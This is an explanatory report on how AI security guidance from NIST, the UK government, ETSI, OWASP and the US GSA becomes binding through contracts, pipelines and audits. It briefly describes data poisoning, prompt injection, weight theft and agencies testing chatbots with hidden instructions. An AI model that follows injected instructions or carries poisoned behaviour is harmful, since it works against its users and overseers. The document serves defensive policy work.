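# How AI security guidance is enforced through procurement contracts, engineering pipelines and assurance processes

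## What AI security guidance is and how it can bind

AI security guidance is published advice on protecting AI models, their data and the systems around them from attack, theft and misuse. Government cybersecurity agencies, standards institutes and industry groups write it, and most of it is voluntary, so a company that ignores it usually breaks no law. The advice gains force when following it becomes a condition of a sale or a release. A buyer can write it into a contract. A developer can add checks based on it to its pipeline, the automated sequence that builds, tests and deploys software or models, so that a release that fails a check does not go out. An auditor can examine whether a company follows the advice, and customers can refuse to buy until the company passes.

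### What AI security protects, and from what

An AI system needs the same protection as any other software, plus protection against additional risks. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) trace these risks to the way AI blurs the usual boundary between a system's code and its data, and to people's use of plain human language to operate it. A model's behavior comes from its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who can change the training data, the weights or the text that the model reads may therefore be able to change what the system does.

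Four threats recur throughout the guidance:

- In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants.
- In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them.
- Theft of model weights gives the thief a working copy of the model to run, study or strip of its safeguards.
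- Tampered components are models, datasets or software libraries that somebody altered before the developer built on them.

A buyer can rarely detect these problems by looking at the finished product. Booth and colleagues warn that some models are too complex for anyone to inspect thoroughly, which could let hidden code run unnoticed. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) expects developers to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It says they should record the source of public training data, such as the web address, and the date and time they collected it, so that when someone reports a poisoning attack they can check whether the bad material is in their dataset. Much of the guidance relies on records in this way, so enforcement depends heavily on who keeps the evidence and who gets to see it.

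### The main documents and their current versions

The most detailed of the texts is Special Publication 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024. It supplements NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, a general catalog of practices for writing secure software, and NIST advises against using the supplement alone. It is meant for producers of AI models, organizations that build systems on those models, and buyers of those systems. It covers development but not deployment or operation.

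Each task in the profile has a priority (high, medium or low), and most come with items specific to AI, which NIST labels as recommendations, considerations or notes. For example, NIST recommends permitting only indirect access to model weights and suggests that developers consider preventing all human access. It also recommends "risk-proportionate" measures, including encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person and computers with no network connection. Private organizations may use the profile voluntarily. Booth and colleagues state that it is "not a checklist to follow" and expect organizations to adapt or omit items.

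The 2024 profile was still current when NIST updated its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, on April 13, 2026. NIST is revising the parent framework. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), released as a draft on December 17, 2025, adds practices on continuous improvement and reliable software updates. NIST planned to finish it by March 31, 2026, but the April page still listed version 1.1 as final.

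NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still in development, may be more consequential. SP 800-53 is the catalog of controls, or specific security measures, for US federal information systems, and an overlay adapts it to a particular use. NIST proposes five overlays for AI, including one for AI developers that would draw on the 2024 profile. They would tie the AI advice to a catalog that federal agencies and their suppliers already use. (NIST changed the project's name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) In November, NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, which are systems that act with some autonomy, and is taking comments until December 18.

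The *Guidelines for secure AI system development* are older and broader. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued them on November 27, 2023, together with 21 other agencies from countries including Chile, Japan and Nigeria. In the NCSC's post on the release, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W explains that they are mainly for companies that build on a model hosted by another organization. They cover four stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. CISA (2023) called them "essential recommendations", which no one is obliged to follow. The two lead agencies promised to review the text regularly, and the UK government based its own code on the 2023 edition.

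That code dates from January 31, 2025. It has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, and for each one the UK government names who is mainly responsible: developers, the operators who deploy a system, or the custodians of its data. Many provisions use "shall", the usual word for a requirement in standards. Under the code's definitions, however, "shall" "indicates a requirement for the voluntary Code", so only companies that claim to follow the code have to meet those provisions. The code was also to serve as the basis for a global standard, TS 104 223, at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, according to Hunton's *UK publishes AI cyber security code of practice and implementation guide*.

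In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on October 12, the British government promised to explore strengthening parts of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks. It is also considering how organizations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. The government still has to work out the details with Parliament, and the announcement does not make the 2025 code compulsory.

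The last of the four texts comes from outside government. OWASP, a nonprofit security community, publishes a Top 10 list of risks for applications that use large language models. The current edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to August 3, is for developers, software architects, security teams and chief information security officers. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the order is:

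1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (giving a system more freedom to act than is safe)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The evidence behind this list has improved. In OWASP's announcement (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, says that contributors tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. Those incidents concern applications, so the ranking provides little evidence of how often anyone steals weights from companies that train models, and the list has no separate entry for weight theft.

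A contract that cites an OWASP item by number without naming the edition could require protection against the wrong risk, because the numbering changes between editions. For example, Booth and colleagues cross-reference an earlier edition, version 1.1, and tie their tasks on guarding model weights to its tenth entry, which was model theft. The tenth entry is now improper output handling.

### Four conditions for binding force

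None of these documents binds a private company by itself. Guidance binds a company only when there is a checkable requirement, a person or organization obliged to meet it, evidence of whether they did, and a consequence if they did not.

Two provisions of the British code show how important the first condition is. One tells developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. A customer can check whether the developer has released a hash, then compute it again and compare. So the provision has a checkable requirement, a named party and a form of evidence, and lacks only a consequence. The other provision says developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" for training data and weights that could be confidential. It is hard to see how a developer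 could clearly fail this, because nobody has settled what is proportionate. A buyer who copied both provisions into a contract could enforce the first, but would end up arguing over what the second requires.

In the NIST profile, Booth and colleagues suggest that a buyer and a producer agree on which of them is responsible for each practice and how each will attest to its conformance. An attestation is a supplier's signed statement that it meets stated requirements. They note that developers can build the practices into an automated pipeline, and they recommend setting up the tools there to generate evidence, or "artifacts", such as a record of a training dataset's integrity and origin. NIST can only recommend these practices to a private company, so any consequence for ignoring them has to come from a customer, a manager or an assessor.

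| | Contract | Pipeline | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkable requirement** | A clause that states the control | An automated test with a pass mark | A criterion in a standard |
| **Who must meet it** | The supplier that signs, and its subcontractors if the clause extends to them | The team that wants to release | The organization that wants the certificate |
| **Evidence** | Attestations, documents, inspection by the buyer | Logs, scan results and digital signatures | Records, interviews and tests that an assessor examines |
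| **Consequence** | The buyer withholds payment, ends the contract or sues | The release stops unless someone approves an exception | The assessor refuses or withdraws the certificate |

Each mechanism tends to have a different weakness. A contract can carry a heavy penalty, but the buyer often has to rely on what the supplier tells it. If the supplier uses another company's model, the relevant information may be held by that company, which never signed the contract. Lawyers deal with this through a flow-down, a term that the main contractor must also impose on its subcontractors, but this works only if the model's developer will accept it.

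Evidence from a pipeline is plentiful and easy to produce, because the tools generate it every time they run. But the company that has to pass the check usually also controls it. Its managers can lower the pass mark or record a waiver, which is a decision to proceed although a requirement is not met. An audit improves the evidence by bringing in an outsider, but losing a certificate harms the company only if customers, insurers or regulators care about it. The mechanisms therefore work better in combination. A contract can require a supplier to run particular checks in its pipeline and to let an independent assessor confirm that it does.

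### The case for government purchasing power

If contracts can make guidance binding, the largest buyer is the obvious place to start. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) is the standard statement of this argument, and it dates from a time when American efforts to manage AI risk rested almost entirely on voluntary commitments. Schoemaker, then a US Air Force officer on a fellowship at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that the federal government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year. Companies that want these contracts, including Microsoft and Google as well as the traditional arms makers, must accept the government's terms.

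Schoemaker's precedent is ordinary cybersecurity. In 2002 Congress passed the Federal Information Security Management Act, which required NIST to write security standards for federal systems. Procurement rules later required suppliers to implement specific controls from those standards and to report security incidents. Schoemaker argues that the effects spread well beyond government work, because a company that changes its processes to satisfy an agency often uses them in its commercial business too. NIST's cybersecurity framework became the "de facto standard" worldwide, a phrase he takes from a NIST summary of public comments.

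This is decent evidence that procurement rules spread a framework, but much weaker evidence that they improve security, since a company can adopt a framework and still run insecure systems. Schoemaker also gives no figure for how often suppliers use federal practices with their other customers.

The main objection is that purchasing power reaches only those who want to sell to the government. A developer that earns little from agencies can decline the terms, and one that offers its model as a free download may have no government contract at all. The sums in Schoemaker's account suggest that the leverage was once modest, since federal awards for AI capabilities came to $3.3 billion in 2022, less than half of one percent of the yearly total. That figure predates the boom in generative AI and is weak evidence of the position today, but the objection does not depend on it. The best reply is that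 the terms spill over into commercial business, which should happen where one set of processes for all customers is cheaper than two. But where a supplier can easily build a separate product for government, it can meet the terms there and leave its other products unchanged.

Even willing sellers may not meet the security clauses they sign. Schoemaker cites a 2022 survey of 300 American defense suppliers in which 70 percent claimed, based on self-assessment, to comply with the cybersecurity rules, but only 13 percent met the minimum. The survey covered conventional security, and there is no reason to expect suppliers to judge themselves more strictly on AI, where the controls are newer and harder to test. The Defense Department responded to this kind of self-assessment with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme for checking contractors' security.

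The buyer can also fall short. Suppliers had to comply with the defense cybersecurity rules by 2017, but the department did not formally require training for the staff who oversee compliance until 2020. Audits are also expensive, so Schoemaker wanted them only for systems whose failure would do serious harm. The federal AI rules of 2024 did not yet separate risks finely enough for that. By his reading, they set the same minimum practices for an AI-enabled sorting arm on an assembly line as for an AI-enabled seeker on a missile.

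## Turning a recommendation into a requirement that can be checked

"Verify the origin of a model before using it" is good advice, but it is hard to tell when someone has ignored it, because it doesn't specify who has to do the verifying, what they should compare the model with, or what would show that they did it. To turn it into a requirement, a drafter has to settle how binding the verb is, who is responsible, which edition of any cited document applies, and what counts as evidence.

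The easy step is changing the verb, so that the recommendation "users should verify" becomes "users shall verify". "Users" is still too vague, because a model may pass from its developer through a reseller to a company that builds a product on it, and each can assume that another has done the check. The drafter can avoid this by naming the system operator, meaning the organization that deploys the system. If the requirement relies on another document for its details, the drafter adds the edition so that both sides read the same text. The hardest part is specifying the evidence that the check was done. One workable version is: "Before deploying a model, the system operator shall compare the hash of each file with the hash that the developer published, and shall keep a dated record of the result."

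An outsider can check that sentence, but it covers less than the advice does. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one whose hash somebody published, not that the developer trained the model on clean data, or even that the page displaying the hash belongs to the developer.

### From the British code to a European standard

The UK government wrote its 2025 code with this conversion in mind. It used "shall" and "should" as standards bodies do because it planned to submit the text to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). In a 2024 consultation, 80 percent of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 percent. The government then added a principle on disposing of models and data, and made data custodians a separate group with its own duties.

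ETSI first issued the text in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223 (ETSI, 2025). In December it became a full European standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025). The two versions differ mainly in who approved them. National standards organizations reviewed the December text and voted for it, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*.

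The wording changed little. Under provision 8.1.2 of the British code, developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others. Both ETSI documents repeat this word for word as provision 5.2.4-1.2. Where ETSI did edit the text, the effect was small. For example, the code allowed that developers "may" show customers their log of changes to a system's standing instructions. The European standard replaces "may" with "can", but neither word requires developers to show the log.

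The process therefore made the text more official without making it stricter. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to publish or endorse the European standard and to withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. Estonia's version took effect on December 31, 2025. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the catalog entry from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists no directive or regulation connected with the standard. The deadlines bind the standards bodies, and the standard remains voluntary for companies. Buyers benefit because they can now cite a numbered text that many countries have approved.

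ETSI also published supporting documents for the standard. Its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives examples of each provision for four imaginary organizations: a chatbot app, a fraud detection vendor, a large model platform and an openly available model. It grew out of a guide that the UK government had commissioned to go with its code. TS 104 216 covers how to evaluate a system against the standard. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* describes a similar companion specification for ETSI's standard on internet-connected consumer devices. That specification gives a method for assessing products, and Germany's cybersecurity agency credits it with making test results comparable. Without an agreed method, two assessors could read the same provision differently. On the hash provision, one might confirm that a developer's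 website displays some hashes, while another downloads the files and recomputes them.

The European standard does not require operators to check a model against the developer's hash before deployment, though it covers most of what a buyer needs to verify the model's origin. Developers must release hashes, and operators must have "processes and tools" to authenticate their assets. An operator could own the right tool, never run it on a particular model, and still argue that it complies.

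The standard is also weakest where one company depends on another. Developers "shall" document their system's design, but only "should" give the documentation to the operators who use it. An operator that works with an outside provider "shall" investigate that provider, but only "should" ensure that it follows the standard. Contracts with cloud companies likewise "should" support compliance. A buyer that wants these obligations to bind the company that trained the model therefore has to change "should" to "shall" in its own contract and persuade the supplier to sign.

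### NIST's control overlays

NIST's overlays adapt existing requirements from its SP 800-53 catalog. Each catalog entry has a control statement that sets out what an organization must do, followed by a discussion that explains it. Many statements contain blanks, called parameters, for details such as how often to run a scan. According to NIST, writing an overlay involves selecting controls from the catalog, modifying them for a particular technology, filling in blanks and adding guidance.

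In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline of the first AI overlay, for organizations that use predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. NIST matches each attack on its list of known AI attacks with controls in the catalog. It assumes that the organization already has the catalog's "moderate" set of controls in place, and tailors the chosen controls to AI.

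The tailoring so far is light. The outline proposes new discussion text for all 11 of its sample controls, but it fills in a blank for only one and does not change any control statement, the part that carries the obligation. That blank concerns how often to scan for vulnerabilities, and the proposed answer is at deployment, after "significant" changes to the model or pipeline, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". The last phrase still leaves each organization to choose the interval. A sample control on quality metrics comes close to a release gate, a check that a model must pass before release, because organizations are not expected to deploy models that miss the metrics. But each organization sets its own metrics.

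The outline has even less on the origin of models. The catalog has controls for provenance (a verifiable record of where a component came from), the authenticity of components and the integrity of software. NIST lists all three as candidates for the overlay but has drafted no AI-specific text for them. An agency can already apply the general controls to a model, but it has to work out for itself what they mean for a file of weights.

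The work is also late. NIST first aimed to release a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the first drafts to between April and June 2026 and the final versions to 2027, if resources allow. When NIST last updated the project page, on October 20, 2026, the page listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline, so a contract signed today cannot cite a finished overlay.

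Even finished overlays will not bind anyone automatically, since NIST states that organizations "are not required to use the provided overlays". They are still likely to be useful, because an agency that already assesses suppliers against SP 800-53 could add the AI controls to the same assessment, with the same staff and forms. NIST is also revising a method for identifying which controls in the catalog are testable, to support continuous monitoring. If that method covers the controls in the AI overlays, a buyer could ask for test results instead of written descriptions.

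### Incorporation by reference and government directives

A contract or law can make a standard binding by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The standard's requirements then become terms of the contract or part of the law. For example, the clause "The supplier shall meet every requirement in EN 304 223 V2.1.1" brings in requirements under 13 principles, including vague requirements as well as precise ones.

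Standards can cite other documents too, so a single line in a contract may add far more requirements than the parties realize. ETSI listed 21 documents in the April 2025 specification as "necessary for the application" of the text. One was a 2022 draft of NIST's framework for managing AI risk, although the final 2023 version was also on the list. Another was the beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities in its own models. A customer could have argued that a supplier that promised to comply with the specification had also promised to follow a competitor's trial policy. In the December standard, ETSI moved these documents to a list of background reading that is "not required for conformance".

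The edition cited in the contract also matters. Under ETSI's rules, a reference with a date or version number means that version only, and a reference without one means the latest version. With a dated reference, the supplier knows exactly what it has agreed to, but the advice may become outdated before the contract ends. In the last year of a five-year contract, the supplier could still be fully compliant with protections designed against the attacks of the first year. An undated reference stays current, but the supplier has to accept requirements that haven't been written yet, and it may raise its price or refuse.

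An undated reference can also fail to cover a replacement document that has a new number. A contract signed in mid-2025 that required compliance with "the latest version of TS 104 223" would not clearly cover the European standard that followed in December, because ETSI gave it a new number. A safer clause names a dated edition, defines its successors to include any document that replaces it, and gives the supplier a fixed period, perhaps six months, to adopt the new text or explain why it cannot. The clause should also state who pays for the change, because otherwise the supplier has a good reason to delay.

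A government directive works differently because it relies on authority over the people who must obey it. In one small example, the US issued an executive order on the term "Super Intelligence" on September 29, 2026, and NIST renamed its overlay project three weeks later. No supplier had to agree, and nobody had to negotiate a price. But an order to agencies directly binds only those agencies. It reaches a private company only when an agency acts on it, usually by putting a term in a contract, which is how the federal cybersecurity rules that Schoemaker describes reached suppliers. Each step from law to contract takes time and gives somebody a chance to weaken the text.

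### One recommendation in three forms

The advice to verify a model's origin could become any of the following requirements. The numbers are illustrative, and SHA-256 is a common way to compute a hash.

- **Contract term:** "Before deploying a model from another developer, the supplier shall compare the SHA-256 hash of every model file with the value that the developer published. It shall keep a dated record for three years and give it to the buyer within ten working days of a request."
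- **Pipeline rule:** "Stop the deployment if the SHA-256 hash of any model file is missing from the approved list."
- **Auditor's test:** "Choose 20 models now in use. For each one, recompute the hash of the running file, compare it with the developer's published value and inspect the record of the original check. Report every mismatch that has no signed waiver."

The contract term has the widest reach, since it covers every model the supplier deploys under the contract, regardless of how the supplier deploys it. But the buyer sees only a record of the check, which a careless supplier can produce on the day the buyer asks for it instead of at the time of the check. If the buyer never asks, the supplier may never do the work. The supplier also has to accept the term. In a hypothetical example in ETSI's guide, a chatbot company's model provider refuses to put security commitments in the contract,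 so the company switches to a provider that will. That works only when a comparable model is available elsewhere.

The pipeline rule runs the check every time, before any harm is done, but it leaves out the reasoning behind the advice. The software can establish that a hash is on the list, but not whether the person who added it had good grounds. If an engineer downloads a tampered model and approves it, the rule will accept that model at every later release. A digital signature, which ties a file to the holder of a secret key, helps with this, but somebody still has to decide whose key to trust. The rule also misses any model that reaches users by another path. In the fraud detection example, ETSI suggests an alert for any change to a model's weights outside the pipeline, which would cover part of that gap.

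The auditor's test restores some independent judgment, because an outsider repeats the comparison and can ask who is allowed to edit the approved list. But the auditor examines only 20 models on one day, possibly months after a bad one went into use. The auditor also chooses them from an inventory that the company compiled, so a model missing from it cannot be selected. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026) reports that ETSI has since published a specification for continuous auditing of AI systems that change over time. More frequent checks should find bad models sooner, but would still miss any left out of the inventory.

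A larger problem with all three versions is that many companies never receive a model file, because they send requests to a model that runs on its developer's computers. These customers have nothing to compute a hash from. ETSI marks the hash provision "not applicable" for the chatbot app, which works this way. Such customers instead need a term requiring the provider to state which version of the model is running and to give notice before replacing it. They still have to trust the provider's statement about the version. For the notice period, ETSI's guide suggests at least a month, with a chance to test the new version.

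### Vague requirements and paperwork

Some requirements are too vague to test, such as the British provision on "proportionate" protection for model weights, which ETSI kept in its European standard. Others are impossible to meet as written. The European standard requires developers and operators to ensure that systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", yet ETSI concedes elsewhere in the standard that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls an organization applies. An assessor has to substitute an achievable requirement, and different assessors will choose different ones.

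The guide is often much more specific. In ETSI's examples, the chatbot company fixes critical vulnerabilities in outside components within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30 days. A buyer could check whether a supplier meets each deadline. But these are examples rather than requirements, and "shall" is not among the verbs that ETSI defines for use in the guide. The obligations are therefore in one document and many of the measurable details are in another. A buyer can fix this by copying the figures it wants into the contract, which is probably the best use of the guide. It should first check that the figures suit its own circumstances, since ETSI does not explain why it chose 48 hours, and a deadline that suits a chatbot may be wrong for a hospital.

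A specific requirement can still measure the wrong thing. Checking for paperwork is tempting because an assessor can easily see whether a document exists. Under the European standard, operators that use a poorly documented model "shall be able to justify their decision" in writing. In the guide's example, the fraud detection vendor finds a model on a public website that raises fewer false alarms than other models. It has no documentation, and its developer cannot supply more details. The vendor records how the model compared with the others and adopts the model. Nobody knows how the model was made, but an assessor who looked only for the written justification would pass the vendor.

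The ETSI standard also requires a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk. The vendor in the example scans the model file for hidden code, tests the model against attacks and tries it first on low-risk cases. These steps could catch some kinds of tampering, but they are less likely to reveal poisoned training data, which may have no visible effect until the model receives a particular input.

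The record still identifies who accepted the risk, and if someone later reports that the model is malicious, the vendor can quickly find where it is in use. But a record of a decision is weak evidence of security. A buyer gets better evidence by asking for a result that would have been different if the control had failed, such as the log of a deployment that the pipeline blocked or a hash that the buyer's own engineer recomputed.

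## The US government's contract clause for large language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts through which much of the US government buys goods and services, so a term it adds can reach the suppliers of many agencies at once. On October 19, 2026, a clause on safeguarding government data in large language models (LLMs) took effect as section 552.239-7001 of the agency's acquisition regulation, the GSAR. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended the clause for the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalog of standing contracts from which agencies place orders, and for its other government-wide contracts. Unlike voluntary guidance, the clause has consequences for a company that ignores it. But it mostly concerns the handling of government data and incorporates little of the guidance on securing models.

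### Class deviations and the memoranda behind the clause

GSA introduced the clause as a class deviation, an authorized departure from procurement regulations that an agency can use before formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a memorandum from GSA's senior procurement executive, allows contracting officers to use the new wording immediately and requires them to use it from a set date. The wording stays in force until GSA either rescinds it or writes it into the regulation after a full notice and comment period. The clause is therefore compulsory for GSA's contracting officers, unlike the model AI clauses that European public buyers can choose to adopt, but GSA could withdraw it quickly.

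GSA added the AI clause to this memorandum on September 28, according to Will (2026) in the FedScoop article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. For existing contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to add the clause. Koses allows this only "with appropriate consideration", which in contract law means that each side gives the other something of value. A supplier in the middle of a long contract can therefore bargain over the change. As of mid-October, GSA planned to add the clause to Schedule contracts on November 6 through an update of their terms called MAS Refresh 34, according to the law firm Wiley (2026) in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That update will probably extend the clause's reach more than new solicitations will, because agencies buy so much through existing contracts.

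The clause draws on two memoranda from the White House budget office. M-25-22, from April 2025, covers how agencies buy AI. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* traces the clause's early ban on training models with government data to M-25-22. M-26-04 concerns the "Unbiased AI Principles", two principles on truthfulness and political neutrality from a 2025 executive order. Agencies must require LLM vendors to supply enough information to show whether a product complies, according to DataBreaches.Net's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors*. Both memoranda bind agencies and apply to companies only through contract terms such as this clause.

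### When the clause applies and when it drops out

The clause covers government purchases of LLMs, chatbots, AI agents, document tools with an LLM inside them and similar products. It applies only if the LLM is a "material feature" of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it.

Wiley describes the clause as "self-deleting", meaning that it stays in the contract but has no effect in certain cases. One is when the contractor uses LLMs only in its own internal systems. Another is when the product has an LLM function that the contract doesn't require, that the government doesn't access and that processes no government data. For example, the clause doesn't apply to a construction firm whose staff plan their shifts with a chatbot, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. It does apply to a word processor with an AI drafting function if the agency's staff use that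 function on their documents.

This saves GSA from sorting every contract in advance, but a supplier's status can then change without anyone signing anything. If a vendor of records software adds AI summaries in a routine update, the clause would seem to take effect when agency staff start using them. A vendor that had never read the clause closely could be in violation the same day.

### Limits on using government data

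Government data means what the government puts into the model, including prompts and uploaded files, and what the model produces from that input. GSA excludes technical information that the system generates, the contractor's preexisting material, and other companies' proprietary data.

The harder cases are records that contain no government document but still reveal sensitive information. A log of how often an agency queries a model is usually harmless, but one showing that the agency's lawyers sent hundreds of questions about one company in a week may reveal an investigation. GSA addresses this by defining "government usage context" to cover records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or together, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the definition closely follows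 a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed at GSA's listening session in July.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the draft from March, shows what limits the agency had in mind for this data. A contractor could use it to perform the contract, to provide the required support and maintenance, and for anything else that the contracting officer authorized in writing. It could not use the data to train or improve models, to target advertising or to inform its business decisions. The draft also contained the nearest thing to a list of security controls:

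- Staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary, and the contractor had to log each instance where the government could see it.
- The contractor had to keep the data logically separate from other customers' data, using measures such as access controls and encryption.
- Data could not leave the agreed premises or services without the agency's written consent.
- At the end of the contract, the contractor had to delete the data, including backups and derivatives, and certify in writing that it had done so.

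An inspector could test the first of these by comparing the access log with the contractor's own system records. The last is harder to test, because a buyer can't easily prove that a copy does not exist. The draft also required "reasonable" safeguards and "adequate" defense in depth, which are as hard to test as the "proportionate" protections in the British code.

In the final text, GSA extended data access to companies that provide services such as cloud hosting, security and technical support, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Without that change, a contractor might have struggled to use an ordinary cloud service.

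### Precedence and flow-down

Schedule contracts usually include the vendor's standard commercial license, as Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* explains. Such a license may let the vendor learn from customers' prompts and may change whenever the vendor updates its website. Under the final clause, GSA's terms override any conflicting company policy or terms of service, including "click-wrap" agreements, so an employee can't sign away the agency's protections by clicking "I agree."

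Precedence determines only the contractor's obligations, so GSA also includes a flow-down requirement. The contractor must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data as part of the purchase. GSA defines a subcontractor as any supplier, at any level, that provides goods or services in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data. This definition excludes a company that does not handle the data, even if it built the model.

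The main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use "best efforts" to investigate its subcontractors when choosing and overseeing them. Its evidence of compliance consists of the flow-down terms in its subcontracts, attestations from subcontractors and records of its investigations. This evidence is all paperwork, so a subcontractor that secretly trained a model on an agency's prompts could sign the same attestation as one that did not.

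Some duties depend on how the agency sets up the product. If a setting controls how long the system keeps chat histories, for example, the contractor must give the agency the guidance, documentation and technical means to set it properly.

### Notices, testing and suspension

The contractor must notify the contracting officer of a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. In March, GSA had applied the same deadline to confirmed or suspected security incidents, and had required the contractor to report them to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, provide daily updates until it resolved them, and preserve logs for at least 90 days. A violation need not involve an attacker; training a model on agency prompts is one example. A duty to report violations would not by itself cover a case where a skilled attacker steals data from a contractor that followed every rule, although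 other contract terms or federal rules may.

The March draft counted the 72 hours from the discovery of the incident, but Wiley describes the final deadline as 72 hours from the violation. If that is literally true, a contractor that discovers a violation a month later has already missed the deadline.

The contractor must separately report, within seven calendar days, any "material change that materially increases" biased output, weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or makes the model less truthful or effective. This matters for security because an update can make a model easier to manipulate without anyone attacking it. But the contractor only has to report a change after noticing its effect and judging it material. In the March draft, the seven days ran from when the contractor identified the change, so an agency could use a weakened model for some time before hearing about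 it. ETSI's guide suggests advance notice, which would give the agency more protection.

The government doesn't have to rely on the contractor's judgment, however, because it keeps the right to run its own automated tests of the model. These can cover safety, bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses, including security. For example, an agency could send the chatbot documents containing hidden instructions and count how often it follows them. In March, GSA had required contractors to provide tools for testing the live system. It also reserved the right to keep its test questions secret, which makes it harder for a vendor to prepare the model for them. The value of the right to test depends on whether agencies have the staff to run the tests.

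If the agency is dissatisfied with what it finds, it can suspend use of the LLM "at any time" or terminate the contract for cause, meaning for the contractor's failure to perform. If it terminates, GSA limits the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs, the cost of taking the system out of service, to 25 percent of the affected order. A supplier can therefore calculate its maximum liability for these costs before it bids.

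### A reseller's chatbot

Suppose a reseller wins a $2 million order to supply an agency with a chatbot. The reseller wrote the interface, but another company, the developer, owns the model and runs it on its own computers. Every question from the agency's staff goes to the developer's computers, where the model answers it. The developer therefore handles government data and operates the LLM, so the reseller has to pass the clause on to it.

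| Company | What it owes | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Compliance with the whole clause, notices of violations and model changes, evidence that it investigated the developer | The agency |
| Developer | The terms that the reseller passed on, and an attestation if the reseller requires one | The reseller |

Suppose an engineer at the developer copies six weeks of the agency's questions into a training dataset, in breach of the terms the developer accepted. The developer discovers the mistake and tells the reseller, which has to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours. The reseller's contract with the developer needs a much shorter reporting deadline, perhaps 24 hours, or the reseller may have no time left to notify the officer.

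The agency can suspend the chatbot immediately. If it terminates the order for cause and spends $700,000 on taking the system out of service, the reseller owes at most $500,000 of that, and the agency bears at least $200,000. The agency has no contract with the developer, so it would normally pursue the reseller. Whether the reseller can recover the money depends on its agreement with the developer. If the developer's standard terms limit its liability to $100,000, a reseller that owes the full $500,000 loses at least $400,000 because of another company's engineer. A reseller that knowingly gave the agency a false attestation could also face penalties for false statements to the government.

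None of this removes the agency's questions from a model that has already trained on them. The developer can delete the dataset, but removing its influence from the weights is much harder and may mean retraining the model. The money doesn't restore confidentiality either.

The reseller may never get this far, because the developer can refuse the flow-down. The software industry group BSA argued over the summer that the clause should apply to LLM service providers only if they build and run custom systems for the government, because other providers are unlikely to be able to comply. A large developer has little reason to renegotiate its terms for one reseller's $2 million order. If it refuses, the reseller would have to find another model or give up the sale.

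The reseller could avoid the problem by downloading a model and running it on its own servers. The model's developer would then never handle government data and would fall outside the definition of a subcontractor. The reseller would have to meet all the obligations itself, with nobody further up the supply chain to attest to how the model was made.

### How the objections changed the text

GSA published the first draft on March 6, 2026 and took comments until April 3. It published a rewritten draft on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by August 3.

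| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", with no definition | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| **Other companies** | Contractor answers for every "service provider" | Separate flow-down clauses for four roles | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data |
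| **Foreign AI** | Ban on foreign systems and components | Screening based on risk | Exceptions to the flow-down for fully open models and open-source components |
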